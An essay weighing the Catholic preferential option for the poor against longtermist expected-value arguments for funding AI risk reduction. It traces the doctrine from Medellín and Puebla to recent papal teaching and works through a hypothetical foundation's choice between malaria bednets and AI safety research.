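# The preferential option for the poor and the weight of astronomical future populations

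## The two claims and the decision on which they collide

The preferential option for the poor ("the option") is the principle in Catholic ethics that the needs and viewpoint of the poor come first in moral and social decisions, without excluding anyone else from concern. It is part of Catholic social teaching, which is what popes, councils and bishops have taught about economic, political and social life since 1891. It is also part of liberation theology, which reads the Christian faith from the side of the poor and their struggle against oppression. Longtermism is much younger and mostly the work of secular philosophers. In *Essays on Longtermism*, Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) describe it roughly as the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority.

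The two claims conflict over artificial intelligence. Some longtermists argue that so many people might live in the future that even a tiny cut in the chance of an AI catastrophe outweighs large benefits to people alive now. Those benefits include food for the hungry and protection from malaria, which the preferential option for the poor puts first.

The question is timely because Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching, to AI in May 2026, and a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic spoke at its presentation, as Catholic News Service reported in *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*. Some AI companies have since called for slower development, so a Catholic body can no longer treat the danger as a worry held only outside the industry.

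### The option for the poor

"Option" here means a commitment, which Christians who hold the principle consider binding. Latin American theologians and bishops shaped the principle in the 1960s and 1970s. A defender would begin from Scripture, where God sides with people who have little power, and Christ counts whatever anyone does for the hungry and the sick as done for him. So a Christian making a decision first considers how it will affect the people at the bottom of society, and tries to see it as they would. When a government proposes a new tax, for instance, a bishops' conference that follows the option first asks how the poorest households will fare, and consults them. "Preferential" refers to order and urgency, as when a nurse treats the worst injured patient first without thinking less of the others.

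Defenders would add that the option is a matter of justice as well as generosity, because many people are poor as a result of arrangements that benefit others. They would also place the option within the common good, the shared social conditions that let people and groups flourish. Catholic teaching does not treat the common good as a sum of individual benefits. This matters here because the argument for giving weight to future populations relies on such a sum.

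### The astronomical argument

Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of saving a hundred lives, with nothing gained otherwise, has an expected value of ten lives.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. An engineered pandemic, for example, could kill everyone. Humanity could also survive with its future permanently ruined, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risks FAQ*, compares to a lifetime prison sentence for an individual.

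AI risk work is research, policy and advocacy meant to lower the chance of a catastrophe caused by advanced AI. *Longtermism*, an essay by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the example of studying the internal workings of AI systems so that people can better tell when a system might pose a threat.

80,000 Hours builds its case on three premises: the lives of future individuals matter, there could be a vast number of them, and people today can affect how their lives go. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, state the moral premise as the claim that how much an event matters does not depend on when it happens. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, defend the premise about influence by arguing that certain conditions last once the world has entered them. Humanity would almost certainly not evolve again after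 extinction, and an AI system that had taken control might keep it for as long as civilisation endured. The effects of most actions become impossible to trace within a few generations, but an action that changes the odds of entering such a condition therefore has effects that do not fade.

The astronomical argument multiplies a reduction in existential risk by the expected number of future people. If that number is enormous (a hundred trillion on the most cautious of the three estimates that Greaves and MacAskill use), even a minute reduction has a very large expected value. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom writes that one might argue that even the tiniest reduction of existential risk is worth more than the certain saving of a billion lives. Strong longtermism generalises this to the claim that effects on the far future matter most in the most important decisions.

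Those who give great weight to future populations do not hold the poor in contempt. Greaves and MacAskill say that the good available in the near future is not small, but that the good available in the far future is many times larger. 80,000 Hours denies that only the interests of future generations matter. Bostrom recommends acting to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, but he calls this a rule of thumb and says that there are clearly other moral ends.

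Bostrom assumes, as a simplification, that the value of lives adds up, so that two similar lives are worth twice one. He also assumes that a life has the same value whether the person already exists or will come into existence as a result of later choices. His sum therefore includes possible people, who will exist only if certain choices are made or humanity survives. Many philosophers doubt that failing to create a happy person makes anything worse. Greaves and MacAskill accept that the case for preventing extinction may depend on controversial views about this, but they reply that the case for reducing AI risk is different. A large population might still exist after an AI takeover, or after a dictator had used AI to entrench himself permanently, and AI risk work would then affect how well those people lived. This reply makes the argument less dependent on possible people, but it still depends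 almost entirely on people who are not yet alive.

### Why the collision comes over AI

People concerned for the future and people concerned for the poor often have reason to fund the same work. Cutting carbon emissions protects people whom climate change is already hurting, so a Catholic funder can support it under the preferential option without any view about how many people will live in the far future. AI risk work is harder to fit under the option because the catastrophe it is meant to prevent has not happened, and Bostrom grants that existential risk can seem impersonal because it has no specific identifiable victims.

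Longtermists have also chosen a comparison that makes the conflict hard to avoid. To measure the most good that money can do in the near future, roughly the next hundred years, Greaves and MacAskill used the distribution of insecticide-treated bednets in malarial regions. They compared this with spending on AI safety and found that the AI spending had by far the higher expected value. The families who need donated nets are mostly the poor whom the option puts first. The same reasoning applies to attention as well as money, so a young graduate who could train as either a development economist or an AI safety researcher would do more expected good in AI safety. Someone who follows this advice gives up a measured benefit for one that experts have had to guess at. Greaves and MacAskill concede that relatively hard evidence supports the estimates for nets, while no hard quantitative evidence exists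 on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work.

80,000 Hours admits that, because resources are limited, people who focus on future generations will give many urgent present needs a lower priority. It answers that every cause displaces some other, so advocates for prisoners or farmed animals also put the global poor lower on the list. This is true, but the preferential option is a rule about whom a decision may displace, and someone who holds it will object to some displacements far more than to others. 80,000 Hours also suggests that a world which took impartiality seriously would spend much more on both the worst-off and the future. Perhaps it would, but a funder today still has a fixed sum to divide between them.

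80,000 Hours also gives a stronger answer. An AI catastrophe could come within the next few decades, in which case preventing it would benefit most people alive today, many of whom are poor. If so, a Catholic funder might have a reason to support AI risk work that doesn't depend on the far future.

### The running case

A hypothetical Catholic foundation has one million dollars to grant this year and two applicants. One would buy bednets and hand them out in a region where malaria kills young children. The other would pay researchers to test advanced AI systems for dangerous behaviour and policy staff to press governments for closer oversight of the companies that build them. No donor has restricted the money to a purpose, and either applicant could use all of it. The trustees can fund either applicant or both. They must write down their reasons because the local bishop and the foundation's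 donors will read them.

A trustee who accepts the astronomical argument will see buying the nets as a serious mistake, however kindly meant. A trustee who starts from the option will ask how the foundation can let children die of a preventable disease to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that may never happen. In his FAQ, Bostrom considers whether people should help those in need now rather than reduce existential risk. He writes that the easy answer is to do both, and that this is perhaps correct, but that the underlying philosophical questions remain unsettled. The trustees may agree with him, but they would still have to decide how to divide a million dollars.

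### Three possible verdicts

An activity should be judged separately from the reason for it. A nephew who visits his sick aunt only because he hopes to inherit has a bad reason, but the visit itself is not wrong. Similarly, the trustees could reject the astronomical argument and still find that they are permitted to fund AI risk work. Three verdicts are open to them.

The option may forbid AI risk work while severe poverty lasts. The whole million then goes to malaria prevention, and a bishops' adviser turns down a partnership with an AI safety group however good its research is. This view is attractive because poor people have often heard that their needs must wait for something more important, and a principle that gives way whenever someone names a large enough number would not protect them. But a ban this broad would seem to cover universities, church buildings and much medical research,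 all of which Catholics pay for while other people go hungry. Its defenders would also have to explain why preventing a catastrophe that would kill the poor along with everyone else does not count as work for the poor.

Alternatively, the option may forbid the astronomical argument but not the AI research itself. The foundation could fund the research because a catastrophe threatens people now living, including the poor, but the trustees could not use billions of people who may never exist to decide between the proposals. 80,000 Hours accepts that one can support work against extinction risks without longtermism, but observes that the weight given to future generations may determine which cause takes priority. A trustee who sets the future billions aside must accept that the AI proposal may lose to the nets or win a much smaller grant.

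The option may instead permit the argument but forbid acting on it at the expense of the poor. The trustees could then count future people in full, but they could not cut the malaria programme to hire AI researchers. They could still hire the researchers by putting off a new headquarters. Longtermists can accept such limits. 80,000 Hours describes a longtermist who accepts "side constraints", moral rules that hold whatever the consequences, and when Bostrom calls existential risk reduction a dominant priority on certain assumptions, he means reduction by methods that such rules allow. Longtermists might well deny, though, that the rule applies here. A foundation that declines to buy mosquito nets takes nothing from anyone in the ordinary sense, and the trustees will have to find out whether the option treats that refusal as a wrong to the poor.

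If the work itself is banned, an AI safety group seeking church partners should look elsewhere. If only the argument is ruled out, the group needs a new case for the same projects. If the limit is on who bears the cost, it can keep its case but has to ask where the church's money would otherwise have gone.

### The order of the judgement

The trustees should begin with what the option requires in the texts that teach it, because a loose appeal to "the poor" would support whichever verdict they already favoured. They then need to work through the arithmetic of the astronomical argument, with its assumptions stated. Next they must decide whether future people count among the poor. If future people who will be poor have a claim under the option itself, the option no longer supports only the nets.

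Anyone applying the option must know whose claims it covers before settling how strong those claims are. The priority might be absolute precedence, under which no benefit to others, however large, can outweigh a claim of the poor. It might be a priority weight, a finite number by which they multiply a benefit to a poor person before adding benefits together. Or it might be a threshold, a level of basic need that society must secure for everyone before it pursues other aims. The choice matters because a hundred trillion future lives would overwhelm most finite weights but make no difference to absolute precedence.

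The trustees can then test whether the case for work on AI risk still holds without counting the billions of future people, and check their judgement against what the Church has taught about AI. They divide the money last, once they know which reasons they can defend to the bishop and the donors.

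## Establishing what the option for the poor requires

The option for the poor has no single official definition. Latin American bishops worked it out at conferences in 1968 and 1979, while theologians developed it in a more radical direction. Popes then made it part of the teaching of the whole Church but rejected some of what the theologians had added. These bishops, theologians and popes usually wrote with an opponent in mind, sometimes an indifferent rich Catholic and sometimes a Marxist priest, and a trustee who wants to quote them against an AI grant needs to know which.

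### Medellín and Gutiérrez

Paul VI opened the Second General Conference of Latin American Bishops in August 1968, and the bishops met in Medellín, Colombia, until 6 September. They wanted to apply the Second Vatican Council, which had ended three years earlier, to their own continent. Luciani (2023), in *Medellin Fifty Years Later*, reports the view that no other continent has taken up the council in this collective way.

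*Poverty of the Church* (Latin American Bishops, 1968) distinguishes three meanings of "poverty". The first is a lack of the goods a person needs to live decently, which is an evil in itself and most often the result of injustice. The second is spiritual poverty, an openness to God that is possible for people who own things. The third is voluntary poverty, a commitment to share the conditions of the needy out of love and to bear witness against those conditions. The option for the poor is for people who are poor in the first sense, and the distinction prevents a comfortable reader from turning it into advice about inner detachment.

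In paragraph 9 the bishops called for a distribution of money and Church workers that "effectively gives preference to the poorest and most needy sectors". This is still among the most useful statements of the principle for a foundation, because it concerns how a Catholic body divides what it has. The bishops asked for a preference within the distribution but did not say how large it should be. They also hoped that religious orders would share necessities as well as what they could spare. The phrase "preferential option" does not appear in the statement.

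A papal text came close to it three years later. In *Option for the Poor*, Surlis finds the meaning of the phrase in Paul VI's letter *Octogesima Adveniens* (1971), where the pope wrote of the "preferential respect due to the poor" (paragraph 23). He added that the more fortunate should give up some of their rights to put their goods at the service of others, so the preference requires sacrifice from them.

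Gustavo Gutiérrez, a Peruvian priest who had advised the bishops at Medellín, published *A Theology of Liberation* in the same year. *The Contribution of Dilexi te to the Open Debate on Liberation Theology* (McKeever, 2026) notes that people often date liberation theology from the Medellín conference. But Gutiérrez gave it a method. He defined theology as critical reflection on what Christians do, in the light of God's word. In this method, commitment to the poor comes before theology, so a theologian who has never shared their life is missing part of the evidence.

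Gutiérrez used "liberation" to mean release from economic and political oppression, people taking charge of their own history, and release from sin, which he considered the root of all injustice. He preferred the word to "development" because he thought that poor countries were poor largely as a result of how rich ones had grown, and that aid would fail if it left this relationship unchanged. Someone applying his approach to the running case would ask why the region has no money to prevent malaria, and would consider the problem unsolved even after the nets arrived.

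In a new 1988 introduction to the book, Gutiérrez confirmed that by "option" he meant a binding commitment, and by "preference" an order of concern that excludes nobody. He said the ultimate reason for the option is God's love, not social analysis or human compassion.

### The words that Puebla fixed

The phrase became official at the bishops' next conference, held in Puebla, Mexico, in early 1979. Opening it, John Paul II (1979) told the bishops to start from Medellín's conclusions without ignoring the "incorrect interpretations at times made" of them. The bishops followed him closely in the conference's final text, the *Documento de Puebla* (1979) of the Latin American bishops' council (CELAM). In the chapter on the option, they reaffirmed Medellín's position, complained that some people had distorted its spirit, and called the whole Church to convert to a preferential option for the poor.

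Boaventura Kloppenburg, a Franciscan who ran CELAM's pastoral institute, published a commentary on the chapter that September. His *Opción Preferencial por los Pobres* collects the places where the bishops qualified the word "preferential". They call the option "not excluding" in paragraph 1145 and "not exclusive" in paragraph 1165. In paragraph 205 they go further, writing that anyone who shuts a single person out of his love while spreading the Gospel does not have the Spirit of Christ.

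Kloppenburg also shows that the bishops at Puebla gave priority to many other things, including religious instruction, work with families and recruiting priests. They called the conversion of the Christian community their first pastoral option. In the chapter after the one on the poor, they made a "preferential option" for the young, some of whom, they observed, lived in comfort. Most of these priorities rank the Church's tasks rather than people's claims, so the comparison is not exact. But because the bishops used the same phrase for two different groups, they can hardly have meant by "preferential" that either group's interests take precedence over everyone else's in every conflict.

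The bishops wrote that the poor merit this attention whatever their moral or personal situation, so a funder cannot reserve it for the deserving. They also repeated the Second Vatican Council's rule that givers must satisfy the demands of justice before offering anything as charity, remove the causes of an evil as well as its effects, and help people in a way that lets them gradually stop depending on it. By this rule, the nets are a good beginning, but a donated net protects a child only while it lasts and does not remove the reasons her family could not buy one.

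In a note to paragraph 1135 the bishops defined poverty as a lack of material goods and also of full participation in social and political life. Kloppenburg lists the document's faces of poverty, including children harmed by poverty since before birth, indigenous people, landless peasants, badly paid workers, the unemployed and neglected old people. Later teaching is similarly broad. *Dilexi te*, Leo XIV's (2025) exhortation on love for the poor, counts people who lack the means to live, people on the margins of society who cannot give voice to their dignity and abilities, and people with "no rights, no space, no freedom". So a migrant farm worker who earns enough to eat may still be poor because no official will listen to his complaint.

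Such a wide definition could make the option useless, since almost any cause helps somebody who is poor in one of these ways. Kloppenburg argued that a general "option for the poor" has no practical value until someone says which poor people are meant and what they need, because the sick need help at once while landless peasants need land reform. The families in the malaria region qualify on every count. An AI safety group could also claim to serve people who have no voice in how companies build powerful systems, but it would have to say who they are and how its work reaches them. Francis's concern for future generations in *Laudato Si'* is relevant to the separate question of whether they can include people not yet born.

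### The dispute over what the poor can see

Liberation theologians usually meant more by the option than an order of claims. In 1977 theologians working for CLAR, the confederation of Latin American religious orders, compared three explanations of poverty in a document quoted by Kloppenburg. According to the first, poor countries are merely behind and will catch up through economic growth under a capable elite. According to the second, society has left the poor at its margins, and reforms can bring them in. The CLAR theologians preferred the third, dependency theory, according to which the rich keep the poor in a subordinate position and only a change of structure will free them. They therefore called the poor "impoverished", meaning that the free decisions of others had made them poor. José Comblin, another liberation theologian, gave this view a religious basis, arguing that God favours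 the poor because other people have rejected them.

Many of these theologians also thought that the poor understand society better than the powerful do, much as someone who cleans an office at night may know things about the company that its directors don't. Some groups went further and made solidarity with the poor a condition for understanding the Gospel.

Kloppenburg attacked both ideas. He argued that an orphan is poor because her parents died, and that droughts, floods and earthquakes impoverish people without anyone deciding it. He added that an option for one class against another would turn the Church into a sect. Kloppenburg was a partisan, and he chose the radical groups' most extreme claims when summarising their beliefs. He is right about the orphan, though, and the bishops at Puebla had acknowledged that unjust structures are not the only cause of misery. Malaria, for example,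 is caused by a natural parasite, but whether a child sleeps under a net and lives near a clinic depends a great deal on decisions about money and power.

The argument continued after Puebla. Christianity Today's *Current Religious Thought* reported that liberation theologians read the bishops' analysis of Latin American society as an acceptance of their own method, while traditionalists relied on other passages. Rome then intervened twice. In 1984 the Vatican's Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith, headed by Cardinal Joseph Ratzinger, later Pope Benedict XVI, issued an instruction against theologians who had borrowed Marxist analysis uncritically and confused the poor of the Bible with Marx's proletariat. The congregation said that it was not rebuking people who responded generously to the preferential option. It also wrote that concern for pure doctrine requires practical service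 to the poor. Leo quotes this passage, which Rome Reports' *Dilexi te* traces to the 1984 document.

The congregation gave a positive account of the option in its second instruction, in 1986. In paragraph 68 it wrote of a "love of preference" for people oppressed by poverty. It held that the option excludes no one, and that the Church cannot express it in ideological categories that would make it a partisan choice. In the same year the bishops of the United States adopted the principle for a rich country in their letter *Economic Justice for All*. In paragraph 16, which Surlis quotes, they wrote that "those with the greatest needs require the greatest response", and denied that the option sets one group against another.

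John Paul II settled the papal wording in paragraph 42 of his encyclical *Sollicitudo Rei Socialis* (1987), where he called the option a "special form of primacy in the exercise of Christian charity". Charity here means the love that Christians owe to God and to every neighbour, and donating money is only part of it. The option gives the poor first place among those neighbours. He counted the hungry, the homeless, people without medical care and, above all, people without hope of a better future among the poor. He also applied the preference to decisions about the ownership and use of goods, which include decisions about a foundation's endowment.

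Two recent popes have moved partly back towards the liberation theologians. In paragraph 198 of *Evangelii Gaudium* (2013), Francis repeated the Vatican's 1986 position that the option is a theological category before it is a cultural, sociological, political or philosophical one. But he added that the poor have much to teach and that the rest of the Church must let them teach it. Francis was preparing *Dilexi te* when he died, and Leo XIV completed it with reflections of his own. In the later chapters, Leo writes that "reality is best viewed from the sidelines" and that the experience of poverty lets people recognise what others cannot see (Holy See Press Office, 2025). He also asks for urgent action against the structural causes of poverty and calls welfare projects provisional. He does not claim that only the poor can know the truth, nor does he adopt dependency theory.

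Each account implies a different test for the trustees. If the option is only a love of preference, a grant passes when it does enough for poor people, whoever designed it. If the option is also a standpoint, somebody has to ask the poor what they need and fear before the money goes out. An AI proposal that would protect everyone, including the poor, could fail this second test if researchers in rich cities wrote it without speaking to any poor people. The malaria applicant could fail it too if nobody had asked the mothers who will hang the nets. Since Leo teaches both the preference and a moderate form of the standpoint, Catholic trustees now have reason to apply both tests.

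### Whether the preference is favouritism

Catholics believe that all human beings have equal dignity, so a preference for some of them needs defending. One objection comes from the Bible, which forbids judges to favour either the poor or the great (Leviticus 19:15). A longtermist could similarly object that impartial concern for everyone seems to leave no room for a favoured group.

Stephen Pope, a theologian at Boston College, gave what has become the main answer in his 1993 *Theological Studies* article, *Proper and Improper Partiality and the Preferential Option for the Poor*. He agreed with the critics that justice often demands impartiality but denied that it always does. Partiality is improper when someone favours a person on irrelevant grounds or denies others what is due to them, as a judge would by acquitting a guilty man because he was poor. It is proper when someone gives more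 care to people who need more, out of a concern that extends to everybody. It is fair for a teacher to spend extra time with a child who cannot yet read, but unfair to change his examination marks. Pope argued that the option, rightly understood, widens people's love and understanding to include those they tend to overlook.

This answers the charge, and it also rules out some beliefs that enthusiasts for the option have held. The poor are not morally better than other people or right in every dispute, and a Catholic may not disregard the rich. Puebla's rule that the poor deserve attention whatever their moral state fits well with Pope's view, because need does not depend on merit.

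Pope's defence may be unwelcome to defenders of the nets, because if greater need justifies the preference, anyone in comparable need can appeal to it. A wealthy man who is drowning needs help more urgently than a poor man with a headache. A supporter of AI risk work could say that people threatened by a catastrophe are also in grave need, whatever they earn. A Catholic can reply that the option does not rest on need alone. In paragraph 110 of the Holy See Press Office text, Leo says that for Christians the poor are "not a sociological category" but the flesh of Christ, and so have a claim that an index of need would miss. Only people who share that belief can make this reply, and they must still decide how to respond when a rich person's need is more urgent.

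### How binding the texts are

The documents differ in authority. The highest kind of Catholic teaching is defined dogma, which Catholics must believe as a matter of faith. No pope or council has defined the option for the poor as dogma. Below dogma comes the pope's ordinary teaching, to which Catholics owe religious assent, a sincere acceptance of mind and will. The Second Vatican Council said that the weight of such teaching depends on the kind of document, how often the pope repeats the teaching and how he expresses it.

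An encyclical such as *Sollicitudo Rei Socialis* is among the most authoritative ordinary forms of papal teaching. The exhortations by Francis and Leo are also papal teaching, though they usually rank a little lower, and John Paul II approved the two instructions. The bishops at Medellín and Puebla wrote for Latin America and the American bishops for the United States, so Catholics elsewhere are not directly under their authority. The theologians Gutiérrez and Pope have only the authority of their arguments. A bishops' adviser would therefore be wrong to quote *A Theology of Liberation* as Church teaching or to dismiss the option as the private opinion of a few theologians in Peru.

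The strongest reasons to treat the option as binding are that popes have taught it for more than forty years and that Leo grounds it in Scripture. In paragraph 31 of *Dilexi te*, he repeats Francis's statement that no interpretation within the Church may relativise the biblical message about the poor. In paragraph 103, he places care for the poor in the Church's great Tradition, the faith that Christians have handed down since the apostles. A Catholic trustee may therefore dispute what the option requires, but not whether it applies.

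In *Economic Justice for All* the American bishops distinguished their moral principles from their recommendations for applying them to particular policies, such as tax rates and welfare programmes. They said that the recommendations depended on facts and on judgements about which people of good will could disagree. The choice between nets and AI research likewise depends on the likelihood of a catastrophe, the effect of a grant and the needs of a particular region. No text on the option settles those facts, so a trustee who takes the principle seriously can vote for a mixed grant without defying the pope.

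The documents have no authority for people who aren't Catholic, but parts of the case can still persuade them. They may accept that greater need calls for a greater response, that the better off should bear the cost, or that people who suffer a problem often know things about it that outsiders miss. The belief that Christ is present in the poor will not move them in the same way. An AI safety group seeking church partners doesn't have to adopt that belief, but it has to understand that its partners hold it and cannot give up the option for the sake of a promising project.

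### What the poor come before

The tradition behind the option rejects one defence longtermists could give for not buying the nets, which is that the decision takes nothing from anyone. In the Holy See Press Office text, Leo quotes John Chrysostom, a bishop of the fourth and fifth centuries, who preached that "not giving to the poor is stealing from them". He also quotes Ambrose, who told donors that their gifts already belonged to the poor. Both sayings rest on the idea that God intended the earth's goods for everyone, so a person who holds more than he needs while others starve is keeping something that is partly theirs.

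But Chrysostom and Ambrose were speaking to people who kept their wealth for themselves. Chrysostom describes his hearer as red in the face with drink, walking past a man freezing in rags. The foundation will give away the whole million however the trustees vote. A critic who accuses the trustees of theft for funding the AI applicant would have to show that the poor are owed that money in a way that the people AI research might protect are not.

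In the other examples too, what must give way to the poor is something people could give up without serious harm. Chrysostom told his congregation to feed the hungry first and then adorn the altar with what remained. Paul VI taught that nobody may keep surplus goods for private use while others lack bare necessities. The Canadian bishops, whom Surlis quotes, put the needs of the poor ahead of "the wants of the rich". In paragraph 90 of their letter, the American bishops placed basic needs before luxury goods, profits that do not serve the common good, and unnecessary weapons. None of these teachers was comparing one attempt to save lives with another, and AI risk work is such an attempt if it does what its supporters hope. But if the grant would mostly pay for conferences and comfortable offices, it is much closer to the altar decorations that Chrysostom put second.

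Near the start of *Dilexi te*, Leo XIV retells the Gospel story of a woman who pours costly perfumed oil on Jesus' head. The disciples object that she could have sold it for the poor, but Jesus takes her side. So a Christian cannot hold that all spending on things other than poverty is wasted. But Leo explains that the woman saw in Jesus a lowly man who was about to suffer, which makes her gift an act of the same love as giving to the poor, so the AI applicant cannot treat the story as general permission for spending on other things.

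Leo's strongest words about time are in paragraph 92, where he writes that the dignity of every person "must be respected today, not tomorrow". He was answering economists who tell the poor to wait for the market to help them, and was not discussing catastrophes that may be decades away. But his reason also applies to a foundation that cancels this year's nets for the sake of a safer future. Poor people have often had to wait for benefits that never came, and the foundation is asking some of them to take that risk again.

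In paragraph 114 he criticises Christians who prefer to work with the rich and influential because they think time spent on the poor is wasted. A critic could apply this to the AI applicant's policy staff, who would spend their days with officials and company lawyers. But in the same part of the document as the option, the bishops at Puebla recommended that efforts to change society give priority to people with the power to make decisions. Lobbying a minister is therefore compatible with the option, as long as it isn't done out of contempt for the poor.

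The option for the poor leaves open how much priority the poor should have, just as it leaves open what they have priority over. Leo writes in paragraph 16 that the preference "never indicates exclusivity", and also that God asks the Church for "a decisive and radical choice in favor of the weakest". One trustee might give 95 per cent of the million to the nets and another 60 per cent. Both could appeal to that paragraph, and neither could use it to prove that the other had disobeyed.

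## Working through the astronomical argument with numbers

The trustees next need to know how much good the AI grant would do if the astronomical argument were sound, and which numbers produce that answer. The arithmetic is simple, but it uses very large and very small numbers, which are easier to write as powers of ten. The number 10¹⁴ is a one followed by fourteen zeros, or a hundred trillion, and 10⁻⁹ is one in a billion.

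### The premises

In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom argued from total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total welfare. Greaves and MacAskill summarise him as concluding that, on this view, people should maximise the chance that humanity eventually settles space. Beckstead reached a similar conclusion from somewhat broader assumptions in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013). Greaves and MacAskill then compared particular ways of spending money. Their figures here come from their 2021 working paper, an earlier version of a chapter in the collection Greaves co-edited.

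The astronomical argument depends on the future being very large. Beckstead gives humanity at least a 1 per cent chance of surviving for a billion years and, if it does, at least a 1 per cent chance of surviving for 100 trillion. Multiplying the two probabilities by 100 trillion years gives an expected future of at least ten billion years. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate is 10²⁴ future lives, with alternatives of 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴ for readers who find that too speculative. The lowest is based on humanity staying on Earth for a million years, in line with other mammal species, with ten billion lives per century. The main estimate allows for settlement of other planets and for conscious digital minds. Such possibilities dominate any average. Even a 0.01 per cent chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10³² expected lives, so dividing the remaining probability differently among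 smaller futures hardly changes the result.

The argument also requires that future lives, including those of possible people, count in full no matter when they come. Beckstead borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which someone buries broken glass in a forest and a child steps on it, either 10 or 110 years later. A discount of 5 per cent a year would make the earlier injury more than a hundred times worse, which Beckstead finds very implausible. Greaves and MacAskill concede that even a modest discount for time itself would defeat their argument. At 1 per cent a year, all the future lives in a steady population would together count for about as much as one century's lives without the discount. They report that almost all moral philosophers reject such discounting, but that only 38 per cent of the economists in one survey agreed with a rate of zero.

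Beckstead also assumes that the value of one period does not depend on what happens in others. He imagines world leaders who approve a defence against asteroids and then learn that a large and happy civilisation once existed elsewhere. He thinks it would be unreasonable for them to care less about humanity's survival as a result. Someone who believes that extra happy lives matter less once there have been many would have to accept that the leaders should care less, or explain why this does not follow.

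The argument also requires that people today can change the odds of catastrophe. Greaves and MacAskill put the chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction at no less than 0.1 per cent over the coming century. They estimate that a billion dollars of carefully targeted spending would avert at least 1 per cent of those catastrophes. Multiplying the two figures gives a cut in risk of one in 100,000. The first figure is well below the median answer of 5 per cent in a survey of 352 AI researchers, but Greaves and MacAskill cite no survey for the second.

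Finally, Beckstead assumes that the value of an uncertain prospect equals its expected value. Given these premises, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million adds 10,000 expected years of civilisation. He considers this at least a hundred times better than making the present century go twice as well.

By "better" he means only that the consequences are better. He says he does not have great confidence in his thesis and has no quick answers about justice, special obligations or how much the present generation should sacrifice. So a trustee who accepted every premise would learn only which grant has the better expected consequences.

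### The inputs for the running case

If malaria prevention saves one life for every 5,000 dollars, the million dollars saves 200 lives. This assumed cost is a little more cautious than the figure of about 4,000 dollars that Greaves and MacAskill took from the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2020. Their figure would give 250 lives, but the difference will not matter much.

Suppose also that the AI grant cuts the probability of human extinction by 10⁻⁹. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that a billion dollars cuts the risk by one in 100,000. If that is right and smaller sums do proportionally less, a million dollars cuts it by 10⁻⁸. The running case uses a tenth of that, in case the applicant is less effective than hoped.

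The expected number of lives saved is the cut in risk multiplied by the expected number of future lives. With 10¹⁴ future lives, the AI grant saves 100,000, which is 500 times as many as the nets. With 10¹⁸ it saves a billion, and with 10²⁴ it saves 10¹⁵. If the trustees accept the lowest of these estimates, the AI grant is expected to save more lives than the nets if it cuts the risk by more than two in a trillion.

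The expected 100,000 lives is an average over a one-in-a-billion chance that the grant prevents extinction and makes all 10¹⁴ lives possible, and a near-certainty that it saves nobody from extinction. The nets would almost certainly save some children, probably close to 200. "Saved" also has two senses here, because a net keeps an existing child alive, while most of the lives counted for the AI grant belong to people who would otherwise never exist.

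### If the danger never passes

The future population will be large only if humanity lasts. Wilkinson's *How to neglect the long term* cites work by the philosopher David Thorstad, who has argued that the expected number of future people need not be very large even if the Earth stays habitable for a billion years. A short calculation shows how that could be.

We can assume that every century carries a 10 per cent risk of extinction and contains ten billion lives. If humanity survives this century, it is certain to reach the next, has a 90 per cent chance of reaching the one after that, then an 81 per cent chance, and so on. The sum of 1, 0.9, 0.81 and all the later terms is 10, so the expected future is ten centuries long and contains 10¹¹ lives. That is about as many people as have ever lived, by Toby Newberry's estimate in *How many lives does the future hold?* The AI grant then saves 100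 expected lives, half as many as the nets.

The result changes with the level of risk:

| Constant risk of extinction per century | Expected future lives | Expected lives saved by the AI grant | Expected lives saved by the nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10¹¹ | 100 | 200 |
| 5% | 2 × 10¹¹ | 200 | 200 |
| 1% | 10¹² | 1,000 | 200 |
| 0.1% | 10¹³ | 10,000 | 200 |
| 0.01% | 10¹⁴ | 100,000 | 200 |

Greater danger therefore weakens the astronomical argument if the danger is permanent. If the risk is 20 per cent a century, the expected future is only five centuries long and the same grant saves 50 lives. Removing all of this century's risk would add only one century's worth of lives, whatever the level of risk, because a higher risk leaves more to remove but a shorter future to protect. An applicant who persuades the trustees that humanity is in great danger weakens this part of her case unless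 she also gives them a reason to expect the danger to pass.

In the table, the 10¹⁴ estimate corresponds to a constant extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 per century. But Greaves and MacAskill put the risk from AI alone at ten times that or more this century, so even 10¹⁴, their most cautious estimate, fits their other figures only if later centuries are much safer.

Even if the risk stays at 10 per cent for ever, the grant can still save more expected lives than the nets. If it cuts the risk by 10⁻⁸, as Greaves and MacAskill's figures imply, it saves 1,000 expected lives, five times as many as the nets.

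### What a safer future would require

The usual reply to the constant-risk calculation is that the present danger is temporary. Parfit, whom Beckstead quotes, thought that wise choices over the coming centuries would bring humanity through "its most dangerous and decisive period". If the risk is 10 per cent this century and 0.01 per cent in every century afterwards, the expected future beyond this century again contains 10¹⁴ lives, and the figure for the AI grant returns to 100,000.

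The dangerous period does not have to be short. If it lasts another twenty centuries with a 10 per cent risk in each, humanity has about a 12 per cent chance of surviving it, and the grant still saves around 12,000 expected lives. The result depends far more on how low the risk falls afterwards and whether it stays there.

This requires the risk to fall to about one in 10,000 a century and stay there for thousands of centuries, through wars and inventions that nobody can foresee. Parfit suggested that this could happen if people spread through the galaxy, because no disaster on a single planet could then kill everyone. But Greaves and MacAskill point out that new technology creates new extinction risks as well as protection against old ones. In the AI takeover they describe, the AI itself settles the stars, so distance might be little protection against the catastrophe that the applicant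 wants to prevent. The work must also do more than postpone the danger. If researchers prevent a takeover in this century but the same threat returns at full strength in every later one, the first row of the table applies again.

Safety alone cannot produce the largest estimates. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* estimates 10¹⁷ future lives by assuming a population of ten billion, with each person living a hundred years, for another billion years, which is about how long the Earth will remain habitable. Reaching 10²⁴ also requires some chance of space settlement or digital minds.

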